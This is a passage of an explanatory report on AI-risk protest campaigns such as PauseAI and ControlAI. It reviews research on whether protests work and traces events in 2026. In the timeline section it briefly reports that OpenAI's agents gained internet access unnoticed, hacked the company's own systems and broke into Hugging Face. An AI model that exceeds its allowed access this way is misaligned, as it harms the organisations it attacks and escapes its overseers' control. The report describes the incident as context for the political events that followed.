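Ministers have good reasons to meet companies that might build data centres or sell software to the health service, so the totals aren't evidence of improper influence. The comparison is also uneven because ControlAI concentrates on backbenchers and the industry on ministers. ControlAI has also briefed the prime minister's office, and these disclosures don't normally include meetings with officials. But the imbalance matters because ministers decide whether a bill gets parliamentary time, and they turned down the one ControlAI's backbenchers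 had introduced.

The industry also reaches lawmakers in more public settings, such as Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, where Google, Microsoft and Meta all gave evidence to an inquiry into AI. In the United States, García Martínez cites a count of 299 federal lobbyists working for Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon in 2024. Some of them would have worked on tax or competition law, but they still far outnumbered ControlAI, which had barely one person in Washington.

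Nobody can make the same comparison for ordinary MPs, because they do not have to publish their meetings with lobbyists. ControlAI has made its briefings fairly visible by naming many of the politicians who signed afterwards, but a technology company that briefs the same MPs does not have to disclose it.

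## What does research on other movements show about effective tactics?

AI risk campaigns are too few and too young for researchers to compare their tactics statistically, so campaigners use evidence from older movements. Much of that evidence concerns uprisings against dictators or protests by hundreds of thousands of people, and it is unclear how much applies to a group that brings 300 people to a march.

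### Non-violent and violent uprisings

The best-known figures in favour of non-violence come from Stephan and Chenoweth's 2008 article *Why Civil Resistance Works*. It covers 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006, nearly all of which aimed to overthrow a government, end an occupation or break away from a state. Non-violent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%. To count as a success, a campaign had to achieve its stated goal within two years of ending and visibly affect the outcome.

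Chenoweth and Stephan attribute the greater success of non-violent campaigns mostly to participation. *Why Civil Resistance Works*, the 2011 book that grew out of their earlier article, argues that non-violence presents fewer moral and physical obstacles to taking part, since people can join a strike or a boycott without owning a gun or being willing to kill. A large movement puts more pressure on the officials, workers and soldiers a government depends on. A government that attacks an unarmed crowd may also lose some of its own supporters. When governments responded with violence, non-violent campaigns were more than six times as likely as violent ones to succeed fully.

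Part of Stephan and Chenoweth's explanation was that soldiers and police would refuse orders more often when they faced unarmed protesters, but their test found no significant effect.

Stephan and Chenoweth's method of choosing cases is open to criticism. They took most of the violent campaigns from a database of wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths, and found the non-violent ones in books and articles about non-violent conflict, with help from experts. They acknowledge that a peaceful movement crushed in its first weeks may leave no record, which would make non-violence look more successful than it is. Small armed groups that the police broke up quickly are missing too, so the comparison may be biased in both directions.

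They also had to give each campaign a single label, even though some, like the African National Congress in South Africa, used both methods. *Sticks, Stones, and Molotov Cocktails* (Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley, 2018) found that rioting was common in campaigns that researchers classify as non-violent. The 53% may therefore partly describe movements that were mostly peaceful but included some rioting. Non-violence has also become less successful. Chenoweth reported in 2020 that fewer than 34% of non-violent revolutions had succeeded since 2010, compared with 8% of violent ones.

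The bigger problem for AI campaigners is that none of the campaigns in this data sought to regulate an industry. Stephan and Chenoweth deliberately left out social and economic campaigns such as the American civil rights movement. A dictator can't govern if enough people stop cooperating. An AI company doesn't need the cooperation of protesters outside its office, but it does need its engineers. If the theory applies to AI at all, the equivalent of a soldier refusing to shoot is a researcher refusing to train the next model, which is a good reason for campaigners not to treat every employee as an enemy.

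Turnout is also on a different scale. Chenoweth noticed that almost no campaign in the data failed if at least 3.5% of the population took part at its peak, and activists turned this into the "3.5% rule". In Britain that would be about 2.4 million people, while the London march of February 2026 drew a few hundred.

### Movements that wanted reform

The sociologist William Gamson's older study, *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), is closer in subject to AI campaigns. It examined 53 American groups that challenged the powerful between 1800 and 1945, including unions, reformers and political radicals. Groups with a single demand generally did better than those with several, and groups that wanted to remove their opponents from power rarely succeeded. This is mildly encouraging for PauseAI, which wants to restrain AI companies, but discouraging for Stop AI, which wants to disband them.

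Gamson found that groups that used violence won more often than those that didn't. Wasow (2020), in *Agenda Seeding*, notes that Gamson thought this might hold only where the public already sympathised enough to excuse the violence. Wasow also points out that Gamson's cases ended before television, which changed how many people saw a protest and what they saw.

Jack Goldstone reanalysed Gamson's data in 1980 and argued that a group's organisation and tactics mattered much less than timing, because groups tended to win during national crises. If Goldstone was right, PauseAI's preparations for a sudden event could matter more than most of its rules. But Gamson's data cover only 53 groups over 145 years, too few to separate the effects of tactics, demands and luck with much confidence.

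### How rain helps researchers measure a protest

If towns with large protests later vote for the protesters' party, the protests may have changed votes, or they may have been large because people there already agreed. Researchers can't assign protests to towns at random, but they can sometimes use rain as a substitute, because it keeps people at home for reasons unrelated to local politics. They compare places where it rained on the day of a protest with similar places where it was dry.

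Madestam, Shoag and colleagues (2013), in *Do Political Protests Matter?*, used this method to study the conservative Tea Party movement. On 15 April 2009, the day US tax returns are due, somewhere between 440,000 and 810,000 people attended Tea Party rallies in more than 500 places. It rained in 588 of the 2,758 counties in the study. The calculation went roughly like this:

1. Compare wet and dry counties that usually have a similar chance of rain in April, since rainy regions may differ politically from dry ones.
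2. Measure how much the rain reduced turnout. It cut the share of the population protesting by 0.082 percentage points, about half of the average turnout of 0.16%.
3. Measure how much the rain changed later votes. In wet counties, the share of the population who voted Republican in the 2010 House elections was 1.04 points lower.
4. Divide the change in votes by the change in turnout. This gives nearly 13 fewer Republican votes for each missing protester, close to the researchers' own estimate of 12.6.

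A protester has only one vote, so most of the effect must have come through other people. Dry counties had about 13% more local Tea Party organisers a year later, and the next year's rallies there were roughly twice as large. People in dry districts were about 6 percentage points more likely to support the movement strongly, compared with an average of 12%. Their representatives in Congress cast about one more conservative vote out of 24 in 2010. Votes for Democrats hardly changed, which suggests that the rallies mainly led people to vote who would otherwise have stayed at home.

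Madestam and colleagues think personal contact explains much of this. They cite interviews in which activists described starting local groups with people they had met at a rally. Their explanation fits the research on how people join movements and supports PauseAI's habit of using protests to start chapters.

### How far to trust the rain

The main statistical objection is that neighbouring counties tend to get rain together, so 2,758 counties don't provide 2,758 separate tests. The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *When do protests affect policy?* (2017), thought the Tea Party study was "more of an N=5 or N=10 thing". In simulations described in *Spurious Weather Effects*, standard tests found nonexistent effects up to 99% of the time, because both rainfall and the outcome followed regional patterns. *Historical Weather Reveals Bigger Uncertainty in Rainfall’s Effect on Turnout*, which replayed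 73 years of weather, similarly warns that the usual calculations may understate uncertainty.

The other objection is that rain may affect politics in ways unrelated to crowd size. Mellon (2025), in *Rain, Rain, Go Away*, reviewed 289 studies and counted 194 possible routes of this kind. Madestam and colleagues themselves note that a wet rally is less pleasant, so the people who did turn up may have gone home less enthusiastic.

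To try to address both problems, they repeated the analysis with rainfall on other dates between 1980 and 2008. None of those dates produced a combined effect as large as the one for the day of the rallies. They also found that rain on that day had no significant link to how the same counties had voted in 2008, before the movement existed. These checks make ordinary regional weather an unlikely explanation for the result. They can't show whether rain weakened the rallies by shrinking the crowds or by making them miserable, but the difference may not matter much to a campaigner.

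This result is harder to apply to AI. The Tea Party held hundreds of rallies on the same day, had heavy coverage on conservative television, and opposed taxes and spending, which were familiar issues. Although it was not explicitly partisan, its measured success consisted of Republican votes. A campaign that wants to stay non-partisan can't tell its supporters which party to vote for, so it has to hope that politicians in both parties notice its rallies and change their positions on their own. The evidence for that is the small change in how sitting members of Congress voted.

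### Peaceful protests and riots in the 1960s

Wasow studied protests led by Black Americans between 1960 and 1972. White-majority counties within 100 miles of non-violent protests moved towards the Democrats, the party more closely associated with civil rights, by about 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points in presidential elections. Violent protests had the opposite effect.

The best evidence on violence comes from the violent protests that broke out in 137 places after Martin Luther King Jr. was assassinated on 4 April 1968. Rain made these protests less likely, so Wasow could use it to estimate their effect, as in the Tea Party study. In counties that were at least 90% white, exposure to a violent protest reduced the Democratic vote that November by an estimated 5.6 to 7.9 points. Rain had no significant effect on the vote when it fell before the assassination or later in April, when few protests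 took place.

Other methods in the same paper gave a loss of less than 2 points, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Wasow then simulated the close 1968 election 10,000 times without the April violence, assuming the violence had lowered the Democratic vote by about 2 points in the affected counties. The Democratic candidate, Hubert Humphrey, won about three-quarters of the simulations. He lost the actual election to Richard Nixon, who had campaigned on law and order.

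Newspapers are probably part of the explanation. Inkstick's *The Power of Protest, Part I* summarises Wasow's finding that a protest with violence by both police and protesters got almost three times as much coverage in the New York Times as a peaceful one. But reports on violent protests used the word "shot" about three times as often, while reports on peaceful protests were more likely to mention civil rights. This held even when the police attacked peaceful marchers. Wasow calls this "agenda seeding", because protesters use an event to put an issue in the news and their tactics influence which issue it is.

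Wasow's finding seems relevant to the attack on Sam Altman's home, after which reporters wrote a lot about PauseAI and asked mainly about violence. But Wasow studied a period with more than 750 violent protests and says that a smaller number might have no effect. Ryan Enos, a political scientist quoted by Stanford Social Innovation Review, also warns that racial tension was near its peak in the 1960s and that the destruction was much greater than in recent unrest. Enos and colleagues found that the 1992 Los Angeles riot moved some local voters towards liberal positions on education spending, so violence doesn't always backfire, but a campaign would be reckless to rely on the exceptions.

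Wasow's evidence on peaceful protest is weaker than his evidence on riots, because he used rainfall to test only the effect of riots. For peaceful protest, he compared similar counties, and the protests may have happened in counties where opinion was already shifting.

Neither Wasow nor Stephan and Chenoweth count law-breaking as violence. Many civil rights protesters broke the law by refusing to leave segregated lunch counters, and Stephan and Chenoweth stress that non-violent resistance can be highly disruptive. Their findings support the ban on violence that PauseAI and Stop AI share, but give no reason to prefer PauseAI's lawful marches to Stop AI's tactic of padlocking a door.

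### Michael Dickens's review of the evidence

Michael Dickens, who writes about effective altruism, reviewed research on protests in *Do Protests Work?* and put the probability that they work, at least in certain contexts, at 90%. The review discloses that Dickens donated to PauseAI US in 2024 and would prefer protests to work.

Dickens looked only at natural experiments, studies in which chance events such as rain approximate a randomized trial. Besides the Tea Party and civil rights studies, three others covered the first Earth Day in 1970, the Women's March in 2017 and the Black Lives Matter protests in 2020. In the Earth Day study, people in places where it rained on 22 April 1970 were less supportive of environmental spending years later, and babies born there in the 1980s had more birth defects. Rain on other days that spring did not predict either outcome.

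The Black Lives Matter study failed the same kind of check. Rain in six of nine periods without the protests also appeared to predict the 2020 election results, so Dickens excluded the study from the main analysis.

Dickens then combined the Tea Party and Women's March results. On average, when an extra 1% of the population protested, the protesters' preferred candidates gained about 12 percentage points of the vote. Journals may be less likely to publish studies that find no effect, so Dickens added an imaginary study with no effect for each real one. The estimate fell to about 6 points and was no longer statistically significant. This is a harsh test, but it shows that the estimate depends heavily on a couple of papers.

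The 90% applies to large, nationwide American protests with aims that many people already accepted. Dickens says it is unclear whether the results extend to smaller protests or more radical demands. Radical demands may be less of a problem for AI campaigns, since many voters already favour slowing AI down. But these campaigns haven't yet held a protest as large as those in the studies, and no natural experiment shows what a few hundred protesters can achieve.

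### What disruption does to support

Peaceful protests can make people angry, especially when they block a road. In *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff ran six experiments in which people learned about milder or more extreme protests. The causes included animal rights, opposition to abortion and opposition to Donald Trump, and the extreme tactics included blocking highways and vandalising property. Participants consistently supported movements less when they used extreme tactics, largely because they felt they had less in common with the protesters. Participants' existing politics made little difference to this effect.

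Roger Hallam, who co-founded Extinction Rebellion and Just Stop Oil, replies to this kind of finding that someone who says "I agree with the cause but hate the methods" has still agreed with the cause. The experiments give his argument only limited backing, because in five of the six, extreme tactics also reduced support for the cause itself. But the researchers showed participants a protest, and in real life those people might never have heard of a quiet one. The dilemma in the paper's title is that the tactics that get people to notice a movement also tend to make them dislike it.

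Groups can sometimes avoid the dilemma by dividing the work between moderates and radicals. In *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions*, Brent Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) tested how people judge a moderate group when they also hear about a radical one. In two experiments with 2,772 participants, on animal rights and climate change, a radical flank (the part of a movement with more extreme demands or tactics) made people more supportive of the moderate group, which looked more reasonable by comparison.

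Radical tactics had this effect, but a radical agenda did not. Stop AI's blockades might therefore make PauseAI look moderate. PauseAI's demand for a global halt probably doesn't do the same for ControlAI, because both groups use polite tactics.

Some evidence of the effect comes from outside experiments. In November 2022, Just Stop Oil activists climbed gantries above the M25, the motorway around London, and stopped traffic over several days. In *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (2024), Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed about 1,400 British people before and after the campaign. Those who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a conventional environmental charity. Overall support for the charity rose from about 50% to 53%.

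The survey had no comparison group, because the whole country could see the news. The United Nations climate conference took place the same month, so people who followed the news more closely than usual might have both heard more about Just Stop Oil and thought more warmly of environmental charities, without one causing the other. The experiments make it more plausible that the radical flank effect is real, but a 3-point gain is small, and Friends of the Earth was already well known.

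A violent flank is riskier. In a 2015 article, Chenoweth and Kurt Schock compared non-violent uprisings with and without an armed group fighting alongside them. They found no consistent direct effect on success, but an armed flank was associated with fewer people joining the peaceful campaign. This is a serious drawback because participation is supposed to be the main advantage of non-violence.

### How the findings fit together

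These studies seem to contradict each other mainly because they measured different things.

| Study | Tactic | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madestam and colleagues | Large legal rallies | Votes for the party closest to the protesters | Rose |
| Wasow | Riots | Votes for the party closest to the protesters | Fell |
| Feinberg and colleagues | Blocking roads, vandalism | Support for the group that did it | Fell |
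| Simpson and colleagues | Radical tactics by a different group | Support for the moderate group | Rose |
| Ostarek and colleagues | Motorway disruption by a different group | Support for the moderate group | Rose slightly |

A motorway blockade can make Just Stop Oil less popular, Friends of the Earth more popular and climate change more prominent in the news in the same week. Whether the blockade helps depends on what the movement lacks. An unknown movement may gain from the attention even if many people dislike the tactic, while one that already has public sympathy has more to lose.

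AI risk campaigners fall between the two. Most Americans already worry about AI, so the subject hardly needs more attention, but probably few of them have heard of any campaign group. The radical flank effect also depends on the audience being able to tell moderates from radicals. British people knew that Just Stop Oil and Friends of the Earth were different organisations, but a casual reader is much less likely to distinguish PauseAI, PauseAI US and Stop AI, so the moderates may share the blame for the radicals' actions. This gives PauseAI a practical reason to distance itself publicly from groups that break the law, whatever it thinks of their motives.

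None of these studies measured whether a government changed a law. A moderate group could gain 3 points of support and still lose to an industry that spends tens of millions of dollars on elections.

### The campaign against genetically modified crops

Historical cases can provide more evidence about how tactics affect laws, though each involves many causes at once. Charlie Harrison, who has written two studies of protest against technologies for the effective altruism community, chose the European campaign against genetically modified (GM) crops as a close comparison with AI. Those protesters also opposed a new, technical product from powerful companies. According to *Go Mobilize?*, they caused a de facto moratorium in Europe in the late 1990s. The European Union approved no new GM crops from October 1998 until 2004.

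In July 1999, Greenpeace activists led by Lord Melchett, a former government minister, cut down a field of GM maize in Norfolk. A jury later acquitted them of criminal damage. They were protesting against GM crops, so even people who disliked the damage could see the point of it. Feinberg and colleagues found that road blockades reduced support for a movement, but Greenpeace was campaigning on an issue that already made much of the public suspicious. British people had recently learned that beef could infect them with a fatal brain disease, after officials had assured them for years that it was safe.

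Harrison drew several hopeful lessons for AI. Polls showed stable public concern, small AI protests had drawn a lot of media coverage for their size, and the biotechnology industry had probably spent more on lobbying than AI companies were spending in 2023, when Harrison wrote. Harrison warned that AI companies' spending could rise quickly, and Leading the Future's fundraising suggests that it has.

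The GM protesters also had political allies. In *Efficacy of AI Activism*, Harrison notes that national governments made the decisions in Europe and were more responsive to public feeling than the US Food and Drug Administration. Green parties sympathetic to the protesters were in the French and German governments. Harrison saw a shortage of similar allies as a key reason for pessimism about an AI pause. Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren have since backed a pause, but neither is in the administration.

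The European rules made the protesters' task easier still. Companies needed approval for each new crop, so a handful of governments could stop the process by refusing to agree. AI companies in the United States can generally train and release a model unless a law forbids it, so PauseAI has to obtain a decision rather than prevent one, as the GM campaigners had to. If Congress created an approval system like the one in the Sanders–Casar bill, later campaigners would have a much easier job.

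European supermarkets also had alternatives to GM ingredients. When customers objected, the supermarkets removed GM ingredients from their own-brand food, and shoppers barely noticed the difference. A company that has reorganised its work around AI would find AI harder to give up.

The biggest difference is geography. American farmers kept planting GM crops, and by 2000 more than half of the country's soybeans were genetically modified, but that mattered little to Europeans who wanted to avoid eating them. If a superintelligence built in California could kill everyone, a European moratorium would protect nobody, except perhaps by making a wider agreement easier to reach. The precedent is more encouraging for people who oppose AI products in their own country than for those who fear extinction.

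A movement's success doesn't show that it is right. Protesters against GM foods won a moratorium even though major scientific bodies concluded that approved GM foods were as safe as conventional ones. AI risk campaigners have more support from leading scientists in their field than the GM protesters had, but the GM case suggests that trust in companies and regulators can matter more than the technical argument.

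### The nuclear freeze

The American campaign for a nuclear freeze made a demand much closer to PauseAI's. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, with each side able to check on the other. Earlier arms control had involved complicated limits that few voters could follow. Forsberg's proposal fitted on a badge as the single word "Freeze", and it didn't require the United States to disarm first.

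The nuclear freeze campaign grew quickly. Senators Edward Kennedy, a Democrat, and Mark Hatfield, a Republican, introduced a freeze resolution in March 1982. That June, up to a million people rallied in New York, and by the end of the year voters had approved freeze measures in nine of the ten states that voted on them. In May 1983 the House passed a freeze resolution by 278 votes to 149.

In May 1983, about three weeks after passing a resolution calling for a nuclear weapons freeze, the House voted to release money for the MX, a new nuclear missile. Some members voted for both. The resolution was not binding, and its sponsors had accepted amendments that weakened it, so politicians could please the campaigners without giving up a weapon. The Senate rejected its own version that October. In 1984 Ronald Reagan, who opposed the freeze, won 49 states against a Democrat who supported it, and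 the movement faded.

PauseAI's leaders can take some encouragement from the nuclear freeze campaign, whose simple demand for a mutual halt won mass support in about two years, roughly how long they hope to take. But the freeze had advantages that AI campaigners lack. The public had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and churches and professional groups had organised against nuclear weapons for decades. Satellites could count missile silos, whereas inspectors would find it harder to see what a data centre is being used to train.

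The political scientist David Meyer argues in *A Winter of Discontent* (1990) that American institutions absorbed the nuclear freeze movement, as politicians adopted its language and softened its demand. The same could happen to PauseAI if politicians do no more than sign statements. Campaigners could guard against this by asking early for votes on money or binding rules, since the vote on the MX missile was a better guide to the House's position than the freeze resolution had been.

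Historians still disagree about what the movement achieved. Reagan softened his language in early 1984, and in 1987 he and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty to eliminate a class of missiles. Some historians, such as Lawrence Wittner, give protesters in America and Europe much of the credit for pushing Reagan to negotiate. Others credit Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985 and wanted to spend less on weapons. Both could be right, because a president who had already told voters he wanted peace would have found a willing Soviet leader harder to refuse. An AI treaty would need a similarly willing government in Beijing, and American campaigners have very little influence there.

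## Have AI risk campaigns changed opinion or policy so far?

A campaign can be very active without changing anyone's mind, so it helps to separate four levels of result. Activity is what the campaign does, such as holding marches. Attention is the notice it gets from journalists and the public. Opinion changes when people believe something new or care more about an issue, and policy changes when a government or company acts differently. A campaign can easily count its own activity, but the later levels involve many more people, so it is harder to tell who caused a result.

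### PauseAI's record

PauseAI has published a lot about its own work, mostly about its activities. Da Rui and Fournes report that the group spent under $600,000 between 2023 and mid-2026, built groups in more than 15 countries and receives about 200 volunteer applications a month. These figures all come from the group itself, and it doesn't say how many applicants are still active a few months later.

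| Level | PauseAI's main evidence | How far others can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | 15 national groups, 200 applications a month, thousands of emails in a campaign around an AI summit in India | PauseAI's own counts |
| Attention | BBC and *MIT Technology Review* reports on the London march; a French survey that *Le Monde* picked up | Anyone can look up the coverage |
| Opinion | No measurement | – |
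| Policy | Google's early access for the AI Security Institute, some months after PauseAI UK's open letter | The timing is public, but the cause is uncertain |

PauseAI also cites its volunteers' phone calls as evidence that it influenced the Senate's 99–1 vote in 2025 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. But governors, attorneys general and much larger organisations were lobbying for the same result.

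PauseAI has done a lot with a small budget. The Future of Life Institute spent $17 million in 2024 alone, about 28 times PauseAI's total for three years. PauseAI's training conference in Brussels brought together around 80 people, some of whom founded a Belgian chapter within weeks. The French chapter has more than 100 paying members and its own staff.

PauseAI UK had few committed volunteers, though. Before September 2026, it estimated that about 20 people spent more than three hours a month on behind-the-scenes work, and that perhaps 100 would fairly reliably turn up when asked. It estimated that, with its existing funding and staff, it had about a 20% chance of reaching 10,000 dedicated volunteers before AI transforms the world.

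### What one public talk did to its audience

PauseAI has no measurements of its effect on opinion, but Greg Kestin and Nate Soares measured the effect of a talk on the same subject. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), they surveyed the audience at a Harvard book event on 11 March 2026. Soares runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit, and co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for about 13 minutes. Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

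Of the about 180 people who attended, 89 answered the survey both before and after the event. They estimated how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming that AI companies went largely unimpeded. Their median estimate rose from 50% to 70%.

The change in the median overstates the shift. People picked one of seven ranges, so the median could only move in large steps, in this case from the middle of 40–60% to the middle of 60–80%. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 went up and 6 went down. The 15 who had heard only a little about the subject moved most, with nine raising their estimate and none lowering it. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it.

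The audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book with an alarming title. Before the talk, 93% of them agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. Even if the talk changed this audience's views, it might not change the views of people who would never have attended.

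The study also had no control group, so it can't separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of attending a talk. Someone who has just listened to a speaker may give a higher number out of politeness, or because an hour of thinking about any catastrophe makes it feel more likely. Kestin and Soares could have randomly chosen half of the people who signed up, sent them to a talk on another subject instead, and compared the two groups.

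Nobody surveyed the audience again, and some of the effect may have worn off by the following week. A campaign needs people who still care when they next vote or hear from a volunteer. The survey also had no questions about a pause or about willingness to act. Kestin and Soares acknowledge many of these problems, but they were also the moderator and the speaker, so an independent repeat would be more useful than a second study of their own.

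The result for newcomers is still interesting because extinction was the least effective topic when Social Change Lab tested what makes people willing to act. That test used short texts. An hour with a speaker who answers objections may work better but reaches far fewer people.

### The turn of September 2026

In September 2026, politicians and the heads of AI companies began calling for a slowdown within days of each other. If campaigns have had a large effect on anything, it should be visible in these calls.

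According to PauseAI's *Into the endgame* (2026), OpenAI halted training of its agents on 4 July, after a crash revealed that they had been hacking its systems. The company patched the holes and resumed training two days later. Less than two weeks after that, the agents broke into Hugging Face.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | OpenAI's agents first get access to the internet, and staff do not notice |
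| 16 July | By this date the agents have attacked Hugging Face |
| 21 July | The two companies disclose the attack |
| 23 July | Members of Congress introduce two AI safety bills |
| 28 July | AI company employees publish the *Pacing the Frontier* letter |
| About 2 September | Sanders and Casar announce their bill to ban superintelligence |
| 8 September | Alex Sobel introduces ControlAI's bill in the Commons; that evening in California, Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic |
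| 9 September | News that Anthropic's head of alignment science agrees with Coxon |
| 11 September | More than 70 British MPs and peers ask the prime minister to back Sobel's bill |
| 12–13 September | Several AI company leaders endorse slowing down |
| 15 September | The Pro-Human Assembly meets in Washington; PauseAI UK protests outside Downing Street |
| 16 September | Elizabeth Warren backs a pause |
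| About 22 September | Donald Trump tells the United Nations he opposes global control of AI |
| 23 September | Sanders and Casar publish the text of their bill |

### What caused it?

Coxon's resignation best explains why everything happened so suddenly. He accused OpenAI and Anthropic of racing to build a self-improving superintelligence and said neither was acting responsibly. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. By 13 September the resignation thread had 169 million views, according to the blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*. Coxon appeared on national television that day.

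Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK also credited Coxon. Interviewed in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026), Miller recalled a first protest in 2023 with just two people and steady growth since then. "And then suddenly last week it has all completely changed," Miller said, and named Coxon as the reason. This is fairly strong evidence of Coxon's influence, because Miller had every incentive to credit the three years of campaigning instead.

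But insiders had given warnings before. The researcher Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI got roughly 6 million views, about one twenty-eighth as many as Coxon's. The employees' letter in July had more than 1,000 signatories but drew much less attention. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi, 2026) quotes a count by Andrew Trask on the evening the letter appeared. Using staff numbers from LinkedIn, Trask found that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's, and 1.9% of Google's and DeepMind's.

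The letter asked the government for help with a future slowdown, whereas Coxon accused two companies by name in his warning and gave up a job. His work also made him harder to dismiss, because people may be more surprised to hear safety concerns from someone who builds the models than from a safety researcher. ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026) calls him a former safety researcher, but by his own account he worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data.

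The Hugging Face attack helps explain why people believed Coxon in 2026 after paying less attention to Leike, because by then an AI system had broken into another company. The attack also fits the events of July better than anything else, because the bills that appeared two days after the disclosure were about transparency, incident reports and shutting models down. It can't by itself explain the timing of September's events, since Coxon resigned seven weeks after the disclosure.

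The role of the companies' self-interest is harder to judge. Dario Amodei wrote that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", then published a plan to keep building. A chief executive might do that because he wanted good publicity or rules that would bind rivals, or because he sincerely feared the technology and thought that stopping alone would achieve nothing. Delaying a finished model without waiting for competitors would have been much better evidence of sincerity. Self-interest probably explains the form of the leaders' response better than its timing, because a senior employee had already agreed with Coxon in public and staying silent would have been awkward.

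Outside campaigning best explains the events that were already under way. Sobel presented ControlAI's bill before Coxon posted anything, and Sanders and Casar had announced theirs about a week earlier. Many of the lawmakers who backed Sobel three days later probably knew the subject from ControlAI's briefings, because more than 70 politicians would be unlikely to sign so quickly if they had never heard of superintelligence.

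PauseAI's *Into the endgame*, published between the employees' letter and Coxon's resignation, urged AI company staff to quit and blow the whistle. It argued that any one of them doing so would send "a powerful signal to the world", and Coxon's resignation did send such a signal. PauseAI might also claim some influence on Coxon, but there is no evidence that Coxon read the appeal.

These explanations fit together reasonably well. The attack made warnings more believable, Coxon's resignation drew attention, and campaigners in Britain had a bill and a list of sympathetic politicians ready. American politicians had their own reason to respond, with an election eight weeks away. The campaigns seem to have contributed much more in Westminster than at the AI companies, where staff and executives were mainly responding to someone from their own industry.

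### Was PauseAI ready?

PauseAI's leaders had long argued that a movement must exist before an opening appears, and they recognised this opening immediately. In *Crunch Time is Now. Drop Everything*, Fournes asked supporters to spend the next few days doing nothing except contacting journalists and policymakers, joining protests and speaking out. He also proposed demanding that Trump negotiate a pause treaty with Xi Jinping and that Britain host a summit to agree on one.

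PauseAI had already told supporters in 2025 that the coming weeks might be the biggest for awareness of AI risk since the 2023 open letter. A group that is always watching for such openings will sometimes be right, so spotting one matters less than what the group does with it.

PauseAI UK protested outside Downing Street a week after Coxon resigned. IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) links the protest to Anthropic researcher Hubinger's estimate of a greater than 10% chance of extinction "within a decade". paddo reports the estimate as covering "this decade", which is less than half as long, so the warning may have become milder as it spread.

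PauseAI's best evidence of influence is its membership. Foot reports that tens of thousands of people signed up within days but doesn't explain what signing up involved. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) reports that a PauseAI rally on 21 November drew about 1,000 people. The London march in February drew 300. That is real growth for a group whose British chapter had relied on about 100 people. But if "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, the rally was at most a twentieth the size of the new list. On 5 December, a London march led by Extinction Rebellion and Pull the Plug drew hundreds.

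There is less evidence that the campaigns have won meetings or votes. Fournes wrote that cold emails offering to brief politicians and journalists were surprisingly likely to succeed, but PauseAI does not seem to have published a count of the resulting meetings. No national legislature is known to have voted on a pause that autumn, and the British government rejected a ban. In October the US government's Super Intelligence Force met for the first time. Hashim and Irwin report that it commissioned a study of AI risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models, and ordered work on incident reporting. This looks more like a response to the Hugging Face attack than to demands for a pause.

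The opening also came about a month before PauseAI's money was due to run out. Da Rui and Fournes had said they needed about $300,000 a year to survive and $1 million to grow as planned. Fournes later announced a donation that should last about two more months, until roughly December, and said that volunteers would run the group again if fundraising failed. The British chapter costs about £100,000 a year. Miller wrote that the central organisation could pay for it only until the middle of 2026, and PauseAI UK later said in an appeal that it had around three months of funding left.

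PauseAI evidently survived October, since it held a rally in late November. It does not appear to have published an account of its finances since then, so it is unclear whether new supporters rescued it or the earlier donation had not yet run out. On 25 November, Gates was still asking for money for grassroots groups, and wanted it within weeks.

The autumn was a poor test of whether a prepared movement can exploit a crisis, because PauseAI was only partly prepared. It had a name people could find, a clear demand and organisers who could call a protest quickly, but too few staff. In mid-2026, da Rui and Fournes had already said that newcomers were arriving faster than the federation could take them in, and Fournes wrote in a September appeal that existing groups were short of capacity. Lack of capacity is a plausible explanation, but PauseAI could use it to excuse almost any disappointing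 result. A fairer test would be to state in advance how many volunteers, meetings or votes a given budget should produce.

### Could quiet influence do more?

Many people who worry about AI risk have preferred to work through experts and officials, and they can cite some results. Britain set up what is now the AI Security Institute in 2023, when PauseAI's protests were tiny. That year, hundreds of researchers and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Da Rui and Fournes concede that governments agreed a moratorium on human cloning without much organised public pressure. The commenter from the French AI safety centre CeSIA thought that whoever was in contact with the White House probably had much more leverage than a movement.

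Some advocates also see the public as dangerous. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, describes colleagues who treat the public as "a kind of wild and crazy god" that somebody might wake with unpredictable results. Grace disagrees, and thinks too much regulation would do tiny harm compared with too little. People who expect AI to cure diseases soon would see much more harm in a long delay, so this part of the argument depends on how likely a catastrophe seems.

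Quiet influence has also failed at times. In 2024, advocates backed a moderate California bill, SB 1047, which covered only the largest and most expensive models. It would have required safety plans and yearly audits, and protected whistleblowers. Leading AI companies opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. California passed a narrower law the following year, after a panel of experts advised Newsom. Experts can evidently win modest rules, but there is less evidence that they can win rules that would be very costly to the industry, such as a pause.

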